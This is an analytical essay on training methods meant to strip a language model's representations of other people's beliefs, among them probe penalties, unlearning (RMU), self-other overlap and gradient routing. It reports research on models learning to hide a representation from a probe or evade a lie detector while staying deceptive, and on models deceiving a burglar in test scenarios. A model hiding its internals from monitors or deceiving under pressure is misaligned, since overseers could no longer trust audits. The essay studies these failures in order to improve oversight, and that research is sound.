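Let *z* be +1 if Anna believes the key is in the drawer and −1 if she believes it is in the jar. Suppose the network encodes this belief in two numbers as *z*(1, 0), and a fixed probe reads the first number. The penalty is the square of that reading, which is 1. If the network encodes the belief as *z*(0, 1) instead, the reading and the penalty are both 0, but a new probe trained on the new activations will recover *z* perfectly from the second number.

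Ordinary training is enough to produce this change. Let the network write *z*(*a*, *b*), starting from *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and suppose later layers add the two numbers together and need the sum to equal *z*. The loss is then

*L* = (1 − *a* − *b*)² + λ*a*²

With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers *a* to 0.8. Later layers now receive only 0.8*z*, so the task loss pushes both *a* and *b* up, and the second step gives *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0.04. Training ends at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, where the task loss and the penalty are both zero.

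Now suppose the developer refits the probe after every step, so that it always has length 1 and points along (*a*, *b*). Moving the belief sideways no longer helps. The loss behaves like (1 − *a* − *b*)² + λ(*a*² + *b*²), which is lowest when *a* and *b* both equal 1/(2 + λ):

| Training | Network writes | Penalised probe reads | Later layers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | *z*(1, 0) | *z* | *z* |
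| Fixed probe | *z*(0, 1) | 0 | *z* |
| Refitted probe, λ = 1 | *z*(0.33, 0.33) | 0.47*z* | 0.67*z* |
| Refitted probe, λ = 8 | *z*(0.1, 0.1) | 0.14*z* | 0.2*z* |

Refitting shrinks the belief, but no value of λ removes it. In this noiseless example, a fresh probe with large enough weights could read *z* perfectly in every row. Real activations contain other information that can make a weak signal hard to detect, although later layers can learn to amplify it.

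The belief representation remains here because the task requires it. If later layers did not use *z*, the loss would be only λ*a*², so *a* would fall to 0 and *b* would stay at 0. A penalty is therefore much more likely to remove belief representations from a system that designs proteins than from one that has to predict what comes after "Anna will look in the".

### Retraining the probe alongside the network

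Gradient reversal makes refitting part of training. The probe learns to read the belief while the network learns to make the probe fail:

min over θ of [*L*_task(θ) − λ · min over φ of *L*_probe(θ, φ)]

θ stands for the network's weights and φ for the probe's. In practice, the developer puts a special layer between the two. It passes activations forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so the update that improves the probe also pushes the network the other way. If both beliefs are equally common, the ideal end point is a probe that can do no better than give each a probability of ½.

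In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested this kind of training on tweets. They trained networks to do a task while hiding the writers' demographic traits. By the end, the probe used in training could predict the traits only at about chance. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the networks and trained new classifiers on their representations, the classifiers recovered the traits well above chance. The original probe had to learn from representations that changed at every step, while the new classifiers could train on fixed ones for as long as necessary.

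Training a network until a linear probe fails completely would achieve only what LEACE guarantees with a formula. In the toy network that stored *L*₀, *L*₁ and *S*, LEACE left enough information for a non-linear probe to work out Anna's false belief. Training against a more flexible probe could penalise that information too, but the probe might itself be inferring the belief from the physical facts. The network would then have to discard those facts to avoid the penalty.

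### Random targets

RMU, the retraining method that lowered scores on dangerous biology, needs no probe. It uses a forget set of text on the unwanted subject and a retain set of ordinary text. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give its loss as

*L* = *L*_F + α*L*_R

*L*_F = E_forget [Σ ‖*h*_t − *c***u**‖²]

*L*_R = E_retain [Σ ‖*h*_t − *h*_t(original)‖²]

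The sums run over the tokens *t* in a text. The vector **u** has length 1 and a random direction, fixed before training, and *c* sets how far the activations should move along it. The second term keeps activations on the retain set close to those of the original model, and α balances the two terms.

If *L*_F reached zero, every token in the forget set would have the same activation at that layer. No probe of any kind could then read a belief from it, but none could read the key's location or Anna's name either. Losing all of this information is acceptable when the forget set contains instructions on growing a pathogen, but a model under a mind-modelling ban should still be able to answer "Where is the key?" after reading Anna's story.

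The matched stories cause a further problem for RMU. Suppose the forget set contains stories in which Anna misses the move, and the retain set contains the same stories with Anna watching. To scramble its activations on the first kind and leave them unchanged on the second, the network has to compute whether Anna missed the move, so RMU would train it to keep the calculation that the ban targets. Putting both kinds in the forget set would avoid this, but the model could no longer follow any story about Anna.

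RMU also depends heavily on its settings. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retained general knowledge into a single score from 0 to 1. When they used RMU to remove dangerous knowledge, the scores of three of their four models changed by no more than 0.01, while the score of the fourth, Mistral-7B, rose from 0.28 to 0.40. Their own version of RMU compares only the directions of activations and adjusts α during training. It scored higher than RMU on three models, but Llama3.1-8B's score fell to zero, almost certainly because its general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

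### A separate direction for each layer

When Atil and colleagues tried an RMU-like loss on toxicity, it reduced toxic output by only 2–3%. They got reductions of 6–24% by training a probe at each of several layers of the original model and penalising the squared readings:

*L*_F = E_toxic [Σ (*h*_i · *w*_i)²]

Here *h*_i is the activation at layer *i* on the last token of a toxic text, and *w*_i is that layer's probe direction. Each layer needed its own probe because the toxicity direction changes from layer to layer. In Llama, the cosine similarity between most pairs of layers was below 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). Penalising one or two layers had little effect, so the main experiments penalised nine, spread from early to late.

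In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss on the activations climbed above 80 in some late layers, and in Olmo3-7B it rose sharply in the late layers, yet both models became less toxic. The improvement may therefore have come from something other than removing those directions. Each *w*_i also stayed fixed during training, so the two-dimensional failure could occur at every layer. Atil and colleagues judged success by the models' output, which can't show whether a newly trained probe would still detect toxicity.

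This objective would suit beliefs better than RMU would, because it targets only one direction in the activation. But one direction per layer is probably too few, since Steele and colleagues found that stated and inferred beliefs each occupy several dimensions and only partly overlap.

### Deleting directions during fine-tuning

A developer can also remove the component along a direction *r* from a model's activations while training it on a new skill, using the edit that Kim and colleagues applied to the refusal direction. Later layers receive nothing along *r*, and no gradient passes back along it, so the new skill can't rely on it. After training, the developer removes the edit and checks whether the model has learned the skill in the intended way.

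Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, helped develop a method of this kind called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) reports that CAFT works to some extent and suggests that its success depends on which solutions fit the training data. Training usually arrives at the solution that is easiest to reach. If both a wanted and an unwanted solution fit the data, the ablation only has to make the unwanted one harder to reach than the wanted one. If only the unwanted solution fits, continued training will eventually produce it despite the ablation.

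A network that can't represent Anna's false belief will predict "jar" when the next word is "drawer", so representing her belief is often the only way to predict the training text correctly. A developer would have to remove such stories from the training data, or stop rewarding correct predictions about what people do, before expecting a deletion or a penalty to last. Deleting a direction during fine-tuning also doesn't by itself remove the belief representations that the model learned earlier.

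### What happened when researchers trained against probes

The clearest comparison of fixed and refitted probes comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers started with two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone had removed. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored every token, and the loss for each token was

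max(0, 1 + *z*(*h*))

Here *z*(*h*) is the probe's output, which is positive for harmful text, so the loss is zero once *z*(*h*) is −1 or lower for every token. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

With a fixed probe, the loss went to zero but the models remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary without much change in behaviour, as in the two-dimensional example. When the researchers kept refitting the probe, harmfulness fell substantially and general abilities changed little.

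They then trained Qwen3-14B using refitted dishonesty probes and tested whether the model contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 test prompts, but the 28-point rise with the set of probes is too large to explain that way.

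New probes still worked on the retrained models. They separated harmful from harmless text with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models, and honest from dishonest text with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99. The researchers welcome this result because auditors can still check the model. Under a ban on the representation, the same result would mean that training had failed to remove it.

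The difference may arise because the penalty in this experiment applied to the model's own answers, so the model could lower it by writing different answers while still recognising harmful text. That ability may even have helped it to avoid writing such text. A penalty on representing Anna's belief would apply to stories that the model reads but doesn't write. Changing its answers would not lower this penalty, so the model would have to remove the representation or move it somewhere the probe can't detect it.

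A penalty also doesn't specify what should replace the behaviour it discourages. The retrained models almost never refused harmful requests explicitly. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The model's answers stayed coherent after the honesty training.

Wehner and Fritz found much smaller effects. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments raised its share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and adding the penalty brought this down to 35%. That is a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts, from a single training run. When they used ten probes and raised the penalty strength λ from 1 to 1,000, the share varied between 32% and 42% with no clear trend, compared with 40% without a penalty. A freshly trained probe detected toxicity in the penalised model with an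 AUC of 0.97, so the representation was still present here too.

### Using a detector only to choose examples

Training can also use a detector without passing a gradient through it. Wehner and Fritz had the model write five replies to each comment and used the probe to pick the least and most toxic. They then trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. Fresh probes afterwards had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.77 when a classifier that saw only the text had picked the replies. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score leads the network to keep the features that the probe uses, but their results are noisy and this explanation is untested.

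Models trained against monitors have in some cases learned to evade them while keeping the behaviour the monitors were meant to catch. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the detector's sensitivity and the training algorithm both affected whether training with a lie detector produced honesty or evasion. Detectors that caught most lies pushed the models towards honesty, while those that missed many left them deceptive. Models were also more honest after training with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, than with GRPO, in which the model keeps trying new answers and has more chances to find one that the detector misses.

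*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to models with up to 405 billion parameters. A linear probe at the middle layer flags suspicious answers for a reliable but expensive reviewer, and a cheaper, more easily fooled reviewer judges the rest. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the largest. Rejecting the flagged answers without using the expensive reviewer worked about as well when false alarms were rare.

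Detectors raised many more false alarms when their training data came from a different source. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. A belief detector trained on tidy stories about keys could have the same problem. Unlike belief representations, the lies in this dataset were also easy to spot from the conversation itself.

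### Training the response instead of the representation

If a ban on mental-state representations is meant to prevent deception, a developer could instead train against deception directly and leave the model's representation of its user alone. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, did this with two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. They collected cases where a model answered a question correctly in a neutral setting but gave a false answer under pressure, for instance when instructed to please a user who held a mistaken belief.

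Penalising the false answers left much of the deception in place. Training the model to give its neutral answer under pressure removed nearly all of it, but the model also began to ignore its instructions, including harmless formatting requests and instructions to keep secrets. Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness". To fix it, they added a short passage to the model's reasoning that identifies the pressure and the user's mistaken answer, then states that neither should change the model's answer. They also included examples of harmless instructions to follow. Deception fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, and the models followed instructions and kept secrets about as well as before.

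This counts against a ban on user models, because the method that worked best relied on the model detecting the user's false beliefs. A ban would more closely resemble the training that caused context blindness. On the other hand, Tang and Khanna leave intact the ability that an uncooperative model would need to deceive someone, and a ban is meant to remove that ability.

### Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap (SOO) fine-tuning penalises the difference between a network's representations of itself and of others. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) takes the idea from research on empathy, which found that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between the brain's responses to their own distress and to other people's, and that people with psychopathic traits show less.

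They trained on pairs of prompts. In one pair, "you" have the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to yourself, and in its partner, Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the outputs of one attention layer on the two prompts:

*L*_SOO = (1/*n*) Σ (*A*_self,i − *A*_other,i)²

In the test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, only the model knows which room it is in, and Bob asks. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. After the fine-tuning, the models deceived him much less often:

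| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive when told to be honest | Deceptive after SOO | Correct about where Bob thinks an object is, after SOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by about 5% in the two larger models and not at all in Mistral. In a different story about a treasure hunt, deception disappeared in the larger models but stayed at nearly 100% in Mistral.

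The test has a weakness, because the model and Bob want the same thing. The room the model would suggest to itself is also the room that would help Bob, so a model that simply confused Bob with itself would look honest. Critics object that the method stops working when people want different things. If someone asks for coffee, the AI should bring coffee to that person, not get itself one. Critics also doubt that the overlap would last in a more capable AI, which would know that it is a different agent from its user and might undo the effect.

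Carauleanu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, and added the test in the table's last column to check that the models could still tell themselves from Bob. In this test, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model must say where Bob thinks it is. SOO is supposed to leave the model able to pass, but passing would violate a ban on modelling minds. The SOO loss is zero whenever the two sets of activations match, however much information about anyone's beliefs they contain. SOO is therefore meant to change how the model treats people while leaving it able to understand them.

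Taken to the extreme, the two aims would lead to the same result. A model that made no distinction between Anna and itself would use its own knowledge of where the key is and predict that she will look in the jar, as memo-junior does.

A second experiment by Carauleanu and colleagues comes closer to a ban. Two simulated agents moved around near a goal and a trap. Only the blue agent could tell the goal from the trap, and it was rewarded for luring the red agent into the trap. The "self" activations came from moments when the red agent was out of view, and the "other" activations came from the same moments with the red agent artificially placed in view. Making the two match trains the blue agent to process the scene as if the red agent were absent. The blue agent's behaviour became much more like that of an agent with no incentive to deceive, even though the reward for deception remained.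 But the networks were tiny, with two layers of 64 units, and they had to ignore another agent's position rather than its beliefs.

### Training signal or audit

A developer who uses a detector in training may no longer be able to trust it to check the result. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a 2026 post by Steven Byrnes, quotes Yudkowsky's warning from 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique" and thinks developers should train only on a model's final output, because they rely on the detector to find out when the model is misbehaving and training against it makes it less reliable.

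Nanda thinks this is too strict as a rule for research. He argues that all training optimises a model for some imperfect measure of what developers want, and nobody has shown that measures of a model's internals are always worse than measures of its output. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons, may be easier to specify using the model's internals. He also points out that interpretability is not yet a dependable test, so there may be less to lose than critics assume. One commenter on his post argued that the burden of proof should be on the people who want to use the technique, because companies will otherwise assume it is safe until somebody shows that it isn't.

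People disagree most about whether to refit probes during training. Nanda expects refitting to make the training more effective, but also to leave developers with a network on which no probe works, whereas a new probe should still work after training against a fixed one. In the experiments on harmfulness and dishonesty, only training against refitted probes reduced harmfulness, which supports his first expectation. New probes still worked afterwards, so the experiments don't support his second, although longer or more intense training might change that.

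Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models but makes an exception for AIs that keep beliefs and desires in separate systems, as he thinks the human brain does. In such an AI, a detector could read the beliefs and use them to train only the desires, so no gradient would push the beliefs to become unreadable. This can't help a mind-modelling ban, which has to change the part of the system that represents the world.

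*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers run their safety evaluations on the model from before the training and release that version alongside the new one. An audit of the old version could reveal goals that the new one might conceal. The audit couldn't establish whether the ban had worked, because the old version was never subject to it.

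The case for saving some detectors for audits is stronger for a ban on mental-state representations than for most other uses. When training removes harmful behaviour, the inspector can see the change in the model's output, so a readable internal signal is useful but not essential. After training to remove belief representations, probes should find nothing if it worked, but they would also find nothing if the representations were successfully concealed. The inspector therefore needs evidence that training did not optimise, such as the matched questions about Anna, the photograph and the copied variable.

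The inspector has to fit new probes to the finished network, on stories that played no part in the penalty. Setting aside a few probes before training isn't enough. In the two-dimensional example, a spare probe fitted to the original network would also read the first number, so it would fail along with the probe used in the loss.

Audits also become less reliable the more often a developer repeats them. Suppose a network that still tracks beliefs has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer who trains 20 such networks, changing something after each failure, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass if the attempts are independent. The developer should therefore report how many networks failed before one passed, and retest that one with detectors not used in earlier rounds.

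## Training the capability into parameters that can be removed

A penalty rewards the network for evading the detector, even if the belief representation remains. Gradient routing instead controls which parameters learn from which text, without changing the loss. The developer confines the unwanted capability to one part of the network during training, then deletes that part. Researchers have used this method to remove topics, a language and some behaviours, so their results apply to a ban on mind-modelling only by analogy.

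### Label, route, train, delete

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Applied to false beliefs, it would work like this:

1. Label the training text. Stories like Anna's go into the forget set, and text with no minds in it goes into the retain set.
2. Reserve some parameters for the capability, such as extra neurons in each layer. Call these the module and the rest of the network the core.
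3. Train on everything with the ordinary loss. On a forget example, the core and the module both help to predict the next word, but only the module learns from the error.
4. Delete the module.

The third step changes the usual update for the core's weights to

*w*_core ← *w*_core − *k*η∇*L*

where *k* is 0 for forget examples and 1 for all others. The module's weights update as normal. Because the labels never enter the loss, the network can't lower its loss by disguising a belief representation.

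Cloud and colleagues tried this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons greatly raised the loss, by 1.94 on ordinary web text and 1.69 on virology. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training on two virology documents. The loss on virology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation lowered the virology figure only to 0.17, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

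### Absorption

The main argument for routing labelled forget text, rather than deleting it, is that labels are never complete and routing seems to catch some of the text they miss. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

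They call this absorption. Routing builds features in the module that are also useful for related text. When the model trains on unlabelled text about the subject, those features help predict it and reduce the error, which leaves less for the core to learn.

For example, suppose the model predicts Anna's belief with strength *c* + *m*, where *c* comes from the core and *m* from the module, and the right value is 1. The loss is (1 − *c* − *m*)². Labelled stories change only *m*, while unlabelled ones change both equally. If half the stories have labels, *m* grows twice as fast as *c*, and training ends with *m* = 2/3 and *c* = 1/3. Deleting the module leaves a third of the ability. If the developer had discarded the labelled half, the core would have trained only on the other half and reached *c* = 1. In general, if a share *p* of the stories have labels, routing leaves the core with (1 −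 *p*)/(2 − *p*) of the ability.

The effect depends on the module being active when the model reads unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each domain its own module and runs only one at a time, so unlabelled forget text trains only the general module. Cloud and colleagues compared the methods on children's stories. The forget set contained every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland. Deleting DEMix's forget module was useless unless every such story was labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than data filtering did, though the model also got worse at the other stories. When the labels were complete, filtering made the capability hardest to restore by retraining.

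### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking (SGTM). The original blocked gradients at the activations, which also distorted learning elsewhere and let some forget text change the core. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then sets the core's to zero. Its module includes attention heads as well as MLP neurons, and it treats three kinds of text differently:

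| Text | What makes the prediction | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Core and module | Module |
| Unlabelled | Core and module | Core and module |
| Retain | Core, with the module set to zero | Core |

The rule for retain text trains the core to work alone, so that deleting the module does less harm.

They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The module took up one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. To imitate a poor classifier, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They then measured leakage by finding how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as the core did without the module. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the core learned about as much as an ordinary model learns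 from 965,000 tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering, by definition, leaks 100% of whatever it misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues also found direct evidence of absorption. When they turned the masking off in a trained model, Spanish text mainly changed the module and English text mainly changed the core, relative to the size of the weights.

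Spanish is an easy target because it has its own vocabulary. To test biology, which is harder, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article a topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. SGTM needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

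To see how deep the removal went, they retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had lost nothing:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model needed two-thirds of that amount to catch up. It behaved much more like a model that had never learned biology than like one whose biology knowledge had been suppressed by RMU. Its small lead over the weakly filtered model shouldn't count for much, though, because the SGTM model was slightly worse in general, which could slow its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two recovered similarly in the later stages.

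### Several modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted developers to be able to switch dangerous knowledge on for vetted users and off for everyone else. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds one small MLP for each sensitive subject beside the large core MLP in every layer:

*h*_out = *E*_core(*h*_in) + Σ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*_in)

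Here *h*_in and *h*_out are the input and output, *E*ᵢ is the module for subject *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. On text about a sensitive subject, training always updates that subject's module, but updates the core only with a probability the developer chooses. On general text, a random module sometimes switches on so the core learns to work with or without one.

Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio instead of the raw loss. They trained an ordinary model on all the data, and for each loss they looked up how far through its training the ordinary model had been when it reached that loss:

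compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model took to reach this loss) / (steps it took to reach its final loss)

A ratio of 1 means as good as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means as good as that model halfway through training.

The researchers used two million children's stories on 48 topics and gave four of the topics a module each. This allowed five profiles, four with a single module on and one with none. For comparison, they trained five separate models on filtered data and tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget.

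| Compute ratio | GRAM | Filtering | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Retained topics | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Forgotten topics | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Forgotten topics after brief fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model almost exactly matched five filtered models. But 0.77 is a high score for a forgotten topic. The filtered models had never read a story on the topic, but they predicted such stories as well as the ordinary model did 78% of the way through its training. A model can learn from other stories most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens.

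When the core never learned from the sensitive topics, the ratio for forgotten topics was still 0.69. When it always did, that ratio rose to 0.89, and the ratio for general topics rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Keeping the core away from a topic therefore lowers its general ability, and it can't remove what the core learns from other data.

Roland and colleagues next tested real dual-use subjects, which have both helpful and harmful applications. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for specialised programming. GRAM again came close to matching filtering. They then fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from a removed subject. MaxEnt lost most of its effect, while GRAM resisted about as well as filtering. This attack used only about half a million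 tokens, making it far weaker than the one in the biology experiment, which used 92 million. They expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

They repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both GRAM and filtering, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the forgotten subjects, and those subjects became harder to restore. The two largest sizes had only one run each. In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues say that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more for a ban on mind-modelling, because a model's ability to manipulate someone doesn't depend on how good it would have been with its module on.

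GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half the labels were removed. The ratio for forgotten subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. When all the labels were present, another method that needed the same amount of training did about as well as GRAM on the dual-use subjects. That method trained the core on filtered text, then trained a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) on each subject. But its performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once, while GRAM's modules could be combined without losing performance.

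All these models were trained only to predict text, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is a particular worry for theory of mind because Bortoletto and colleagues found that such training made the beliefs of others much easier to read from small models. It might therefore rebuild in the core the capability that routing had kept out.

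### Labelling text that involves minds

Very little text is about false beliefs in the way that a Wikipedia article can be about biology. Fiction depends on what characters know and want. In dialogue, each reply depends on what the other person has understood. Instructions are full of guesses about the reader. For example, a writer includes "check that the power is off" because someone might wrongly assume it is.

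Biology was 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, and each of GRAM's dual-use subjects was about 0.25% of the training data, but text that involves minds could easily be most of an ordinary training set. If the developer routed all of it to the module, the core would have to learn English from the rest, such as tables, formulas and product specifications. Letting the core learn from some of the routed text would improve its English but also teach it about people.

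Labelling single words would waste less. In "Anna will look in the drawer", only "drawer" depends on her belief, and only because she is wrong. If she had seen the move, the key's real location would be enough to predict the word. A developer could therefore ask a strong language model to mark only the words that differ because someone is mistaken, which would produce a much smaller forget set.

Word-level routing has a technical problem, though. In the version that Cloud and colleagues used for virology, the mask applies only at the position of the labelled word. A network also processes beliefs earlier in the text, for instance at the sentence that establishes what a character can see. The error on "drawer" would still flow back through the attention heads and train the core at those earlier positions. Cloud and colleagues suspect that some capabilities will need routing that takes whole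 sequences into account. SGTM's masking could also solve this, if the developer calculated the gradients for marked and unmarked words separately.

The labels would also be wrong in systematic ways. The experiments with Spanish and the dual-use subjects left out labels at random, whereas a labeller of mental states might reliably catch "Anna thinks" but consistently miss a contract clause that relies on the other party not noticing something. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence, since routing greatly reduced models' cheating on their training tasks even though the monitor that supplied the labels always missed certain kinds of cheating.

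### When the core can do it anyway

The more basic problem is that the core may learn the same skill from text with no people in it. Return to the example in which the model predicts Anna's belief with strength *c* + *m*, and suppose that predicting a copied Python list uses the same core weight *c*. Code is retain text, so it adds a loss of (1 − *c*)², which only the core can reduce. Assume that every false-belief story has a correct label:

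| Training data | Core (*c*) | Module (*m*) | Left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled belief stories | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled belief stories and code | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Code in the training data is enough by itself to raise *c* to 1. The module then adds nothing, so deleting it has no effect. Filtering would fail for the same reason.

Real networks probably fall somewhere between the two rows. Sahin and colleagues found that beliefs, photographs and code share much, but not all, of the machinery for outdated records. A core trained on code would learn to keep an old value after the original had changed. It might not learn that Anna still has the old value because she was in the garden when it changed. The module would then hold only that link between seeing and knowing, which may be quick to relearn.

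A user could also supply the link in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM models, like filtered ones, to be vulnerable to prompts that contain the missing knowledge. Such a prompt might have to be very long for biology, but for false beliefs one sentence might be enough, such as "People who didn't see a change still believe the old version."

The developer also cannot avoid the problem by moving all record-keeping into the module. If the code is unlabelled, the model may come to depend on the module to track copied variables, and deleting the module will then damage the model's ability to program. SGTM's rule for retain text prevents this by making the core handle code without the module, but that also ensures that the core learns to keep outdated records.

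### Filtering the data instead

Much of GRAM's appeal is that one training run replaces five, but a permanent ban needs only one version of the model. Training that version on filtered data costs no more than ordinary training. Filtering is probably the better choice for a system with a narrow technical job. For example, a developer can train a protein-design model on protein sequences, with no fiction in the data, and doesn't have to label anyone's beliefs.

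A language model is a harder case because so much of its training text would have to be removed. Filters also remove a lot of text that they shouldn't. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it removed more than 8% of the training data. Mental states are a vaguer target than hazardous biology and appear in far more text.

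Routing has two other advantages over filtering. The developer can test the same model with the module on and off, which lets the inspector measure directly what the deletion removed. Cloud and colleagues also suggest monitoring how strongly a module activates as a sign that the model is using the capability. Before deletion, a module for mental states could serve as a detector, though it would be unreliable if the core also performs part of the computation.

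### The nearest experiment on social reasoning

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that routes reasoning about minds into a module, deletes the module and then tests the model on false-belief tasks. The closest is *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* by AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), who copied every layer of a small pretrained model four times to make four "experts", for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one expert in each layer.

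Training took three stages. First, GPT-4o labelled each phrase in 3,055 worked answers with the expert that should handle it, and each expert trained on its own phrases. The social examples included false-belief questions from BigToM, conversations from FANToM, another theory-of-mind benchmark, and tests of irony, deceit and emotion. The router then learned to choose the experts. Finally, the whole model trained on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples without expert labels, and the experts largely kept their specialisations.

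The router used the social expert more for sentences that people rated as more concerned with mental states (*r* = 0.7). Removing the social expert slightly improved the models' performance in mathematics and made their replies in sample conversations more analytical and less sympathetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report false-belief scores for the models after the removal.

Even if they had, the result would be hard to apply to a ban. Each of the four experts began as a full copy of the same pretrained layer, so the logic, language and world experts also started with whatever the original model knew about people, and deleting the social expert removes only one of the four copies. The researchers also searched for units that respond to theory of mind and found them only weakly concentrated in the social expert, although they had just 10 pairs of stories to search with.

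Their results also suggest that a module should include attention heads. In a variant where the experts shared attention heads and differed only in their MLPs, the larger models failed to specialise. GRAM's modules are also MLPs with shared attention, but much of the belief tracking identified so far happens in attention heads. SGTM looks like the better starting point because it reserves attention heads as well as MLP parameters.

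### A topic or a general skill

Some evidence suggests that social reasoning would separate from other capabilities. Han and colleagues compared the most important MLP neurons for each pair of their 46 tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, even though nobody had trained the models to keep social reasoning separate. If ordinary training already separates social reasoning in part, routing may only need to determine which parameters hold it.

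The capabilities that routing has removed most convincingly have their own subject matter or vocabulary, such as virology or Spanish, but tracking beliefs is an operation that applies to any subject.

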